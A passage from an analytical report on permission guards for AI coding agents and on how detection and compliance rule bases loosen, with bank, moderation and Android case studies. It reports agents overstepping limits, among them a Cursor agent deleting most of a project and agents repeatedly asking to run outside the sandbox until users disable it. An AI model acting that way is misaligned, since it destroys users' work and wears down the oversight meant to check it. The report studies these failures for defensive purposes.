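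The rarity of harm has a similar effect even on people who bear the whole loss. If one action in a million is harmful, someone whose agent takes 1,250 actions a day will see about one harmful action every 800 days. Until then, everything they see suggests that the prompts are pointless.

### What users of coding agents switch off

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets Claude Code run any command that starts with `python` without a permission prompt. Such a rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs.

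It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows practically anything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users wrote such a rule. Broad rules are common either way, and Anthropic says their share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

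Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since a single click on a harmless command counts. It is more worrying that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off, though some of those may have run on disposable machines with little to damage.

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits in internal use of Codex. "A sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another agent without approval checks. The researchers blame the friction of asking people to authorise ordinary network requests and simple scripts.

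Some users probably don't realise how much they are allowing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows a Codex prompt for replacing one word in one file. The prompt's second option approves that edit and all later uses of `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user has permission to change.

The same study links loosened checks to damage. Of its 290 public reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and the other 83 describe weaknesses. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports, and in 80 of those the user had let actions run without approving each one. In one case, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

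The 80 reports prove that unchecked agents do damage, but we can't tell from them whether these agents do more damage per session than agents whose users approve each action. The 80 are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start unchecked, but the two percentages are hardly comparable. The reports cover 13 products over two years, and people only report damage they notice and care about.

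They also suggest that people can loosen the checks even when the harm from a miss is immediate and falls on themselves. In 83% of the reports that record when the user noticed, the user noticed immediately, and many users lost their own files. In 40% of the cases where the outcome is known, the user could not fully recover the data. Leaks that nobody noticed are presumably missing from the sample, so delay may matter more for stolen passwords than for deleted files.

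All-or-nothing settings make the problem worse. The study describes agents that repeatedly ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, until the user disables the sandbox altogether. Microsoft had a similar problem with Windows Vista, released in 2007. Vista's User Account Control asked for confirmation when a program needed administrator rights, and users who tired of the prompts could turn the feature off. Windows 7 added levels in between, and by default it no longer asked when users changed Windows's own settings. A middle level like this removes some of the most irritating prompts and keeps the rest.

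### U.S. Bank sets its alerts by headcount

Having to pay people to review flagged items gives an institution another reason to loosen its checks. U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, used 22 automated queries to search its transactions for signs of money laundering. From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set the system to produce a fixed number of alerts each month and capped the six queries that produced the most, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

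Under such a cap, the alert threshold depends on staffing. If investigators can review 1,000 alerts a month, the threshold falls at the 1,000th most suspicious case. When the bank takes on more customers, there are more cases, but investigators can still review only 1,000. A transaction suspicious enough to raise an alert one year can then go unreviewed the next. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period, and one employee wrote in notes that it was "a risk item" that the number of alerts increasingly depended on staffing alone.

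Besides the caps, a rule blocked further alerts on an account for 90 days after the same kind of query had flagged it, however suspicious the account looked. A limited review in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts that were worth investigating.

The bank knew what it was missing because, from 2007, it ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of cases that had fallen just short of raising an alert. If hardly any of these cases deserve a suspicious activity report, the threshold is probably low enough. In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% had led to a report over the past year. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), says that the share regularly exceeded 25% and reached 80%.

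Those rates are very high for cases the bank had decided not to review. At the 19 banks in the 2017 survey, only about 4% of the alerts that staff reviewed led to a report. At the survey's rough cost of $150 per alert, U.S. Bank could have produced additional reports for about $300 each, compared with an average of $3,750 at the surveyed banks. As with other such reports, nobody knows how many would have helped an investigation.

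Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned the chief compliance officer in 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could easily argue that the test results called for more reviews. Employees later mentioned the caps in a presentation they prepared for the chief executive, but the chief compliance officer removed the references.

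The bank eventually reviewed several past six-month periods, which produced about 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of suspicious activity. It attributed 1,528 of those reports to the limits on alerts. About 9% of the new alerts led to reports, compared with 50% in the tests. The lower rate is unsurprising, because the tests sampled only cases just below the threshold, while the later review also included cases further below it and covered other failures.

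In February 2018, prosecutors charged the parent company with two felonies and agreed to defer prosecution for two years. The bank and its parent owed prosecutors, FinCEN and the bank's main regulator about $598 million, allowing for overlaps between the penalties. FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 in 2020. Doubling a team of 30 investigators at an assumed $100,000 each would have cost $3 million a year. So the caps lost money even for the bank, but the penalties came almost six years after it stopped the tests.

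### TD Bank allows changes in one direction

TD Bank knew about the U.S. Bank settlement. A senior compliance executive told an internal committee that U.S. Bank had ignored or discontinued its below-threshold tests, and that TD ran such tests on all its scenarios, the rules that generate its alerts. But TD tested only one of about 40 scenarios between 2018 and 2022, according to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024).

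TD expected every department's budget to stay level from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose by about 26%. Two executives responsible for that work listed staying within the policy as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. They could take credit for the savings before anyone could see what the bank was failing to catch.

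The Justice Department says TD added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that when staff found the list of high-risk countries was out of date, managers approved only changes that would keep the number of false positives the same or reduce it, so staff could remove countries but not add any. A later review of cash-machine withdrawals found that adding all the missing countries would increase monthly alerts by more than 250%.

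Some of the monitoring was ineffective. In 2020, TD added payments made through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These raised an alert when a personal account received $10,000 or sent $9,000 within five days. But customers could send at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the Justice Department concluded that the scenarios covered activity that effectively could not happen. The bank cited them to a regulator as its Zelle monitoring.

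TD blamed outdated technology, and it did have serious technical trouble, including two long system projects during which it froze changes to its scenarios. FinCEN considers underinvestment the root cause. The pattern of changes supports FinCEN, because a system too fragile to modify should have stopped TD from removing old scenarios as well as adding new ones. This isn't conclusive, since switching a scenario off is usually easier than building one.

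Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. TD pleaded guilty in a $1.8 billion resolution (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*), and FinCEN imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

### Meta raises its bar for removing posts

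In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its filters by requiring "much higher confidence" before they took content down. The filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and Meta would act on milder ones only after someone reported the post. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but make fewer wrong removals.

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States then fell by half, while the amount of violating content on the platform largely stayed the same for most types of violation.

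The first result, a halving of mistakes, is less impressive than it sounds, because Meta could have achieved the same by cancelling half of its removals at random. A better measure is the share of removals that are wrong. Meta put this at about one in ten in the third quarter of 2025, the low end of its December estimate, so the decisions themselves may have improved only slightly.

The second result is better evidence that the change was reasonable, because it suggests that many of the removals Meta stopped making had prevented little exposure to harmful posts. However, Meta measures violating content as a share of all views, so harassment that mostly reaches one victim hardly affects the figure, even if it is very harmful. The result also covers only "most types", so some may have got worse.

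Meta at least tracked both kinds of error after the change, whereas U.S. Bank had stopped measuring what it missed. Meta also kept the filters active for severe violations, which fits the cost rule because a larger loss from a miss justifies acting on weaker evidence.

### When is loosening correct?

An operator should remove a prompt if it costs more than the harm it prevents. If a user needs ten seconds to answer a prompt, each one costs 17 cents at $60 an hour. If the user catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and a harmful command costs $10,000, the prompt is worthwhile only when more than about one in 8,000 of the commands it covers is harmful. In a repository the user trusts, running the project's own tests is probably harmful much less often than that. Removing the prompt for those tests might even make the user safer, if answering fewer pointless prompts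 leaves them more attentive to the others.

Users often make the mistake of judging an allow rule by the command that prompted it. Someone interrupted 20 times by the same harmless script may write `Bash(python:*)`, though a rule for that script alone would be easy to justify. The broader rule also allows any Python command the agent might run after misreading the task or following malicious instructions in a web page. Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules that broad, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

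Staffing limits are harder to judge, because adjusting a threshold to the number of reviewers is sometimes right. If a team can handle only 1,000 cases today, it does best to review the 1,000 most suspicious, and the earlier analysis of congestion supports raising the threshold when the queue is long. But operators make a mistake if they keep the threshold high when more reviewers would be worth their pay.

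Let $h$ be the harmful share of the cases just below the threshold, and $\mu$ the number of cases a reviewer can decide in an hour. If those cases currently go ahead without review, an extra hour of reviewing prevents an expected loss of

$$\mu\,(1-m)\,h\,L$$

At 30 cases an hour, a 10% miss rate and a harmful share of 0.94%, as in the earlier queue, an hour of review costs $60 and saves about $2,500 if the actions would otherwise run. An operator who raised the threshold to let such cases through without review would be hiding a staffing shortage. If the guard instead denied them all, an hour of review would save about $310, mostly by letting harmless work proceed. The operator should still hire reviewers, but being understaffed is much less dangerous when unreviewed actions don't run.

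Below-threshold testing supplies the estimate of $h$. Reviewing 20 cases is enough to expose a threshold as bad as U.S. Bank's, because half of them would be suspicious. Confirming that a guard's threshold is right takes far more cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.02% of cases are harmful, reviewers would have to examine about 15,000 and find none harmful, which would take 500 hours at two minutes each. They would also have to stay alert throughout, because any harmful cases they missed would make the sample look safer than it is.

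The history of a threshold is easier evidence to get. It is a bad sign if the threshold rises when staff leave but never comes down when the team grows, or if the operator approves only changes that reduce the number of alerts. A temporary exception with no end date is also suspect. TD "paused" a scenario for large cash deposits in 2011 and left it off for at least a decade, during which it would have raised more than 150 alerts about one group of customers.

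Below-threshold tests also cover only what the rules examine. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's automated monitoring excluded 92% of its transactions by number, worth $18.3 trillion. Even perfect testing of all 40 scenarios would have revealed nothing about those transactions. An allow rule creates the same gap, because the commands it covers run without anyone being asked to approve them. The operator has to sample those commands directly to find out what the rule lets through.

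## Do rule bases improve or degrade over the years?

Long-lived rule bases grow, and they gain exceptions much faster than they lose them. Little is known about whether they also get better at catching harmful activity, because operators track false alarms much more closely than misses. Guards for AI agents are new, so the evidence comes from rules that detect attacks, block adverts and restrict what phone software may do.

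### What would count as improvement?

The number of rules says little about how good a rule base is. Four other quantities are more useful:

1. the share of rules that fire at all
2. the share of a rule's alerts that are right
3. the harmful behaviours that at least one rule would still catch
4. the share of exceptions that somebody has gone back to check

Growth is useful if the rules cover more behaviour without being wrong more often, or are wrong less often without covering less. It is easy to improve either measure by letting the other get worse. An operator can have very few false alarms by excluding everything doubtful, or miss nothing by alerting on everything.

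Whether a rule fires is the weakest of the four measures, because a rule for a rare attack can be valuable even if it doesn't fire for years, while a noisy rule fires constantly. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) applies a stricter test to rules at a commercial security centre, counting a rule as good if it helped to detect an incident. Rechecked exceptions are the hardest to count, because someone who checks an exception and decides to keep it usually leaves no record.

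### Do rules settle down?

Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced 6,859 detection rules through nine years of edits, up to April 2026. These rules search computer logs for signs of an attack. Of these, 4,204 come from Sigma, a community project whose rules security teams convert for their own monitoring software, and 2,655 from the software company Splunk.

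Most edits to such files don't affect what a rule detects. To find the ones that do, Long and Evans converted each version of a rule into a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", and put the branches in a standard order so that cosmetic changes disappeared. They then compared each tree with the next version's and recorded what was added, removed or moved. About 9% of revisions (12,902 of 146,566) changed the detection logic. Long and Evans had GPT-5 judge whether each of these was meant to widen coverage, reduce false alarms or do both.

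| | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules whose detection logic changed at least once | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| Of the changed rules, those that both gained and lost conditions | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| Of the changed rules, those that alternated between wider coverage and fewer false alarms | 29.8% | 26.2% |

The last two rows exclude the 44% of rules whose logic never changed. Of all rules, about 32% in each collection both gained and lost conditions, and 17% of Sigma's and 14% of Splunk's alternated in purpose. Rules that gained and lost conditions didn't necessarily change direction over time. Two-thirds of such Sigma rules did both only within single revisions, which often just replace one condition with another.

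Some rules alternated between looser and stricter tests. One Splunk rule detects new administrator accounts by combining two events, the creation of an account and its addition to the administrators' group. One version raised an alert if either event occurred, the next required both, and the one after that accepted either again. About 13 months later, the maintainers tried a hybrid. Long and Evans think the maintainers kept revisiting the choice partly because they had no data from live use on which version worked better.

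False alarms seem to get a faster response than gaps in coverage. When two revisions in a row aimed to reduce false alarms in a Sigma rule, the median time between them was 32 days, compared with 125 days when both aimed to widen coverage. But widening coverage was the more common purpose, at 41% of Sigma's logic changes against 30% for reducing false alarms, so the rules are not simply getting narrower. GPT-5 inferred these purposes from the text of the rules, and the checks on its labels mostly tested whether it had identified what changed, which is easier than working out why.

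### Why exclusions stay

An exclusion is a condition under which a detection rule does not alert. One Sigma rule detects programs that access the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials, because attackers do this to steal passwords. By November 2021 the rule had seven blocks of exclusions, one of which listed three programs by their full paths, including Task Manager. A maintainer noticed false alarms from a fourth program, `taskhostw.exe`, and added its path to the list without changing anything else in the file.

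Whoever added the exclusion could see the false alarms and stop them in a minute. To remove it, someone would have to find out why it was added, check whether the excluded program still sets off the rule, and risk bringing the false alarms back for everyone who uses it. Nobody is responsible for doing this, and no alert will prompt anyone to, because the exclusion has stopped the alerts.

This explanation comes from Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, who followed exclusions through the 8,234 Sigma revisions that changed detection logic. For each version of a rule, they counted the distinct excluded conditions ($E$), the values listed inside those conditions ($V$), and the conditions that select what the rule looks for ($S$). A revision counts as adding an exclusion if

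$$\bigl(\Delta E > 0 \;\text{ or }\; (\Delta E = 0 \text{ and } \Delta V > 0)\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta S \le 0$$

The LSASS edit qualifies through $V$ because it lengthened an existing list without adding a condition. Such edits made up 31% of the additions, and comparing only the rules' structure would miss them.

By this test, maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 89.9% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. Three-quarters of the removals came in the first year and almost none after the second.

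Early tuning doesn't explain most of the exclusions added to rules. The median rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026, though most rules still had none.

The test registers when a rule's list of exclusions gets longer but not when its list of things to detect does, a flaw its designers don't discuss. Another Sigma rule looks for sensitive Windows tools that someone has renamed to disguise them. Each time its maintainers add a tool to the watch list, they also have to exclude that tool under its normal name. One revision added a version of PowerShell to both lists. The rule then covered more, but the formula appears to count the change as a plain exclusion, because $V$ rose and $S$ stayed the same.

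This could affect a fair number of cases. About 950 Sigma revisions both widened and narrowed a rule, according to Long and Evans's labels, while Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's test found only 73 that widened a rule and added an exclusion to make the wider version usable. One of them also checked a sample by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 detected additions that could be decided, which implies roughly 1,360 true additions instead of 1,642. Other errors, such as counting a respelled exclusion as a withdrawal, have the opposite effect. The imbalance would disappear only if the ratio were badly wrong.

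### Is a lasting exclusion a mistake?

Correct exclusions should stay in place, so if all 1,642 had been correct, maintainers would have had no reason to remove any, and the ratio would have looked even worse. The timing of removals is also ambiguous. People may notice exclusions only while they are new, or they may remove the bad ones quickly and leave the good ones in place.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tried to separate these readings by asking whether maintainers take more care when more is at stake. They used labels linking Sigma rules to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The Sigma rules they studied cover 329 techniques, and 84 of those depend on a single rule. An exclusion on one of these rules opens a gap that no other rule in the collection fills, so careful maintainers should revisit such exclusions sooner than others.

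They found no sign of this. Maintainers had removed 8 of the 71 exclusions on sole-coverage rules (11%) and 175 of the 1,268 on other rules (14%), and the difference in persistence was not statistically significant ($p = 0.49$). But 71 exclusions are too few to rule out a real difference, and the true removal rate for sole-coverage rules could plausibly be from 6% to 21%. Rule writers also assign the technique labels themselves, and nobody checks them. Maintainers also may not have known when a rule was the only one covering its technique.

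The conditions in an exclusion are better evidence of how much it weakens a rule than its age is. The LSASS exclusion specifies a full path inside a protected Windows folder, so an attacker would already need high privileges to put a program there. An exclusion for any file called `taskhostw.exe` would be much less safe, because an attacker can give a malicious program that name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an ordinary program could match 64% of the excluded file paths just by using the right name or folder. The true share is probably lower, because they classified each path separately, and some exclusions also require a second condition, such as a location under the Windows folder.

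The most worrying case is a rule that detects programs loading a Windows component used to manage backup copies, which ransomware does just before it encrypts files. The rule gained 27 exclusions. Three later disappeared, but only because a maintainer had respelled them. In October 2022, the maintainers made the rule ignore every program in the two "Program Files" folders. They acknowledged in a comment that this was too broad, telling users to replace the folder with the exact applications they run, but the exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

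The problem could be better or worse in live deployments than in public repositories. Sigma's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so a team that uses the rules unchanged inherits exclusions for software it has never run. A careful team can tighten the rules in its own copy, but the public history wouldn't show this. The repositories also contain no alerts, so we can't tell from them whether an exclusion ever hid an attack. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite work by Uetz and colleagues, who could evade nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a real company's network. Such gaps are therefore a practical concern, though this result doesn't show how many of them come from exclusions.

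### Most rules never fire

*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) uses the rules and alerts of a company that monitors hundreds of other organisations' networks. NCC Group's *Ruling the rules* identifies the company as Fox-IT. The company combined commercial rule sets with its own set, which grew from 20 rules in 2008 to 2,065. Over nine years, the roughly 130,000 rules on record produced 62 million alerts.

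| Rules that | Number | Share of all rules |
|---|---|---|
| raised at least one alert | 19,744 | 15% |
| together raised 80% of the alerts | 672 | 0.5% |
| contributed to an incident that analysts investigated | 6,720 | 5% |
| contributed to an incident with real risk | 2,618 | 2% |
| contributed to detecting a successful attack | 80 | 0.06% |

The 85% figure for rules that never raised an alert is probably too high. The alert logs end in mid-2018, but the rule histories run to 2021, so rules added after mid-2018 could not appear in the logs.

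In the paper, 0.5% of the rules seem to have produced over 80% of alerts but not of incidents, although the abstract gives that figure for both. According to the main text, about 4,800 rules were needed to account for 80% of incidents, and only 89 of the 672 noisiest rules contributed to an investigation. The 106 successful attacks involved 80 different rules. An operator who kept only the busiest rules would therefore lose much of the rule base's value, and nobody could have known in advance which of the quiet rules would matter.

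The company's own rules did better than the ones it bought. They made up 3% of all rules but appeared in 27% of the incidents that analysts judged genuine. On average, 74% of the incidents involving one of its own rules were genuine, compared with 68% and 65% for rules from the two commercial suppliers. The company's rule writers could learn from its in-house analysts and correct a rule that misfired, but they left the commercial rules unchanged. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that advantage, because the company wrote its rules for different and often more serious threats. It also compares sets of rules with each other, so it doesn't show that any of them improved over time.

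Most of the feedback was about false alarms. In-house rules that had caused at least one false incident had their detection logic changed 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.45 times for rules whose incidents were all genuine. In a sample of 50 updates to the company's rules, 36% made a rule more specific and 10% made it more general.

*Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people who write or manage attack-detection rules at nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised and 16 by its false alarms, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. The interviews suggest that judging rules this way is common, and a team that does so will tend to make its rules raise fewer alerts whether or not they get better.

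Some teams clear out old rules. Seven of the nine organisations aimed to cover the threats to a specific network, and five of those seven removed rules the network no longer needed, such as rules for software it had replaced. They could do this because their rule sets were small enough for people to review by hand. Teams with tens of thousands of rules generally kept the old ones in case an old attack came back.

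Ad blockers have a similar problem. EasyList is the most popular public list of rules for blocking web adverts. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) found that its maintainers had added 124,615 rules over nine years and removed 52,146. When the researchers applied the list to 10,000 websites every day for 74 days, 90% of the rules that block or exempt web requests never matched anything. Some of those rules were probably useful on other sites or on pages that require a login, which the test didn't visit.

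Age affected the two kinds of rules differently. Among EasyList rules that matched at all, those already on the list when the test began matched about six times a day on average, while newly added ones matched less than once. The most useful rules tend to be old and general, like one that blocks addresses containing `/ads/`. The monitoring company's own rules led to the most incidents in their first weeks, then to fewer as attackers moved on and organisations fixed the weaknesses. A guard's rule about deleting shared files will probably age like the EasyList rules, and a rule about one malicious package like the monitoring company's.

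### What changes when the rules guard an agent?

When no rule applies, a detection system stays silent, while a fail-closed guard that sends unmatched actions to a person asks for a decision.

| | Detection rules | Fail-closed guard |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers a harmful action | It goes ahead without an alert | The guard asks a person |
| No rule covers a harmless action | Nothing happens | The guard asks a person |
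| People tired of interruptions add | exclusions | allow rules |
| One of these exceptions is too broad | Some attacks raise no alert | Some harmful actions run without review |

A guard's operator therefore finds out about missing rules, which a detection team often doesn't. But most of the actions that no rule covers are harmless, so every new tool or unfamiliar command increases the pressure to add an allow rule. The problem in the last row is just as bad for a guard as for a detection system, because an allow rule, like an exclusion, removes the prompts that might have led somebody to reconsider it.

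Since 2013, Android has had a policy, maintained by Google, that controls what each part of the system may do and refuses anything that no rule allows. There is no reviewer to ask, so when a refusal breaks something, a developer has to change the policy. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) describes a common practice in which developers extract the refusals from a log with a tool called `audit2allow` and write rules to permit them. This is quick, but the log doesn't show which actions the system *should* have refused.

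Im and colleagues measured the policy by counting every permitted combination of actor, object, kind of object, and permission. In one early revision, the number of rules fell from about 1,000 to 200, while permitted combinations rose from 214,000 to 2.3 million. A Google engineer had replaced many specific rules with a category that could do almost anything. According to the note on the change, this would stop the refusals, and Google would tighten the rules over time.

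Google did tighten them over about a year and a half, by adding narrow rules and cutting back the broad category, which was out of use by the release of Android 6.0. So a rule base can recover from drastic loosening, at least when one organisation owns it and keeps working on it. The Sigma maintainers, by contrast, left each user to tighten "Program Files".

Counting permissions is also an imperfect way to measure safety. After researchers found a serious flaw in Android's media software in 2015, Google split one powerful media service into several weaker ones. The number of rules and permitted combinations rose sharply, even though each new service could do less than the old one. An operator who reported only the size of a guard's rule base could mistake an improvement like this for a loosening of the rules.

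Overlapping rules make a permission harder to withdraw. Im and colleagues found 23 separate Android rules that granted the same permission, many without mentioning the component that received it. Deleting any one of them would have left the permission in place. Similarly, if an operator removes an allow rule for `python`, a broader rule for the whole project folder may still let the agent run the same scripts.

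It isn't known how long operators keep allow rules for agents. If they lasted as long as Sigma's exclusions, a team that added ten a month would still have about 320 of its 360 rules in force after three years, many of them for finished projects. Unlike an unused detection rule, which only takes a little computing time, an unused allow rule still lets an agent act without review. Unused allow rules are also the easiest to remove, since the guard can log which rule permitted each action, and removing one that has gone unused for months is unlikely to add many prompts.

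## How far do past decisions reduce future escalations?

A learning guard saves each human decision as a rule, so that nobody has to answer the same question twice. If this works, the queue should shrink as decisions accumulate. But some requests will be of a new kind, and for some familiar kinds the right answer changes from case to case.

### How many requests are new?

Statisticians have a simple estimate of how often something new turns up. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, worked it out for samples of animals and credited the main formula to Alan Turing. If $N$ is the number of animals in the sample and $n_1$ is the number of species that appear exactly once, then

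$$P(\text{the next animal belongs to a new species}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

You can see why by taking one animal out of the sample and looking for its species among the rest. The species is missing only if that animal was the only one of its kind in the sample. This is true of $n_1$ of the $N$ animals, so about $n_1/N$ of them would each have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

For a guard, the animals are requests and a species is a kind of request that one rule could cover. Suppose reviewers have decided 10,000 requests, and 600 kinds came up exactly once. About 6% of new requests will match no past decision. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of this estimate is at most about $0.618/N$, where $N$ is the number of requests decided. With 10,000 requests, the typical error is below 0.8 percentage points. With only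 100, it could be nearly 8 points, so the estimate is of little use in the first days of a deployment.

At the company with 200,000 daily actions, manual approval at Codex's rate would have produced 14,400 requests a day, which would take 480 hours to review at two minutes each. If 94% of them matched a saved decision, people would still have to review 864, which would take 29 hours at the same pace. They would probably need longer, because unfamiliar requests are likely to be harder to judge than average.

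Further progress is slow if a few kinds of request are common and many are rare. Suppose the number of kinds grows with the square root of the number of requests. The share of requests that are of a new kind then halves each time the number of past decisions quadruples, and reducing it from 6% to 0.6% takes a million decisions.

An operator may also want two decisions about a kind of request before making a rule. By Good's method, the chance that the next request is of a kind seen exactly once is about $2n_2/N$, where $n_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice in $N$ past requests. If 200 kinds have come up exactly twice, waiting for the second decision raises the share of requests sent to reviewers from 6% to 10%.

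The formula assumes that requests are independent and come from a mix that doesn't change. Agents' requests violate both assumptions:

- **Bursts.** If every new kind arrived in a burst of ten requests and never came back, no kind would have come up exactly once. The formula would give zero, even though one request in ten would be the first of its kind.
- **New tools and tasks.** If a tenth of next month's requests come from a tool that has no rules yet, the unmatched share starts at about 15% instead of 6%.

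Very low estimates are unreliable even when the assumptions hold. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that the relative error doesn't always shrink with more data, so a figure like 0.1% could be wrong by a large factor. The operator also has to count the requests handled by saved rules, because nearly every request that still reaches a person will look new.

### Broader rules, fewer prompts

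The number of kinds depends on how much each rule covers. A rule for one exact command is useless if the command contains a temporary filename that never recurs, while a rule for the whole tool would match every later call, including the harmful ones.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a guard that lets the user choose something in between. It describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does to it, such as read or delete it. When an agent asks to read a file, the user can allow that file, its folder or a wider part of the project, and ConLeash saves the choice as an allow rule. A later call runs without a prompt only if it stays within a saved rule in all four respects.

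Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions by six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 of them went beyond what the user had authorised earlier. In one case, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. An "always allow" rule for the whole tool caught none of the 291, because it checks only the tool's name. ConLeash, which uses narrower rules, caught 278, so it would have sent at least 19% of all calls back to a person.

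But most of the 278 were probably harmless, so many of the extra prompts would have prevented no harm. The 95.5% catch rate is also inflated, because Li and colleagues labelled the calls using the same definition of a boundary that ConLeash enforces. In a separate test with 16 people, saved rules let 41.9% of calls run without a prompt. The participants did only a few short tasks, so the figure could be quite different after months of use.

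A guard can also predict the user's answer instead of saving rules. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that learns from a user's past data-sharing decisions and those of similar users. Its predictions matched the user's decisions 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it was confident. Slightly more history improved its accuracy substantially. But high agreement with users doesn't show that a model can identify risky actions, because a model that approved everything would agree with Claude Code's users on 97% of their prompts.

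### What if people write the rules in advance?

A familiar request will still go to a person if nobody is willing to decide it in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

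The study compared three permission designs:

- **Per-action approval.** Participants decided on all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** A model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

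| | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules did not reliably save time compared with per-action approval, as the true difference could be anywhere from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

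Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, so they left most decisions for later. Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but that drop overstates what their rules achieved. Only about two of the 7.1 prompts saved came from an "allow" or "never" rule, and the other five were for actions that no category covered.

The time result may understate how much time rules save over longer use. Participants spent about 31 seconds writing rules, and they spent about 44 seconds less answering prompts than the per-action group did. On a second day, they wouldn't have to write the rules again.

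Protection was weaker mostly because participants approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and allowed 15. The other 199 went to participants, who approved 133 of them. If they had approved 40.3%, as the per-action group did, the design would have blocked about 61% of overreaching actions, roughly the same as per-action approval.

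The study can't show why participants with written rules approved so much more. The rules may have made them feel protected already, although they didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups. When prompted about actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, participants still approved 24 of 56.

The recruitment also weakens the comparison. The study first assigned people to conditions at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules condition. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 participants. They didn't create the result, since the gap with per-action approval grows to 25 points without them. But excluding them leaves only 16 of 94 participants in the condition. That is surprisingly few if the random assignment was even, and more people may have dropped out when they had to write rules. If the people who left were more careful,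 the measured gap would be too large.

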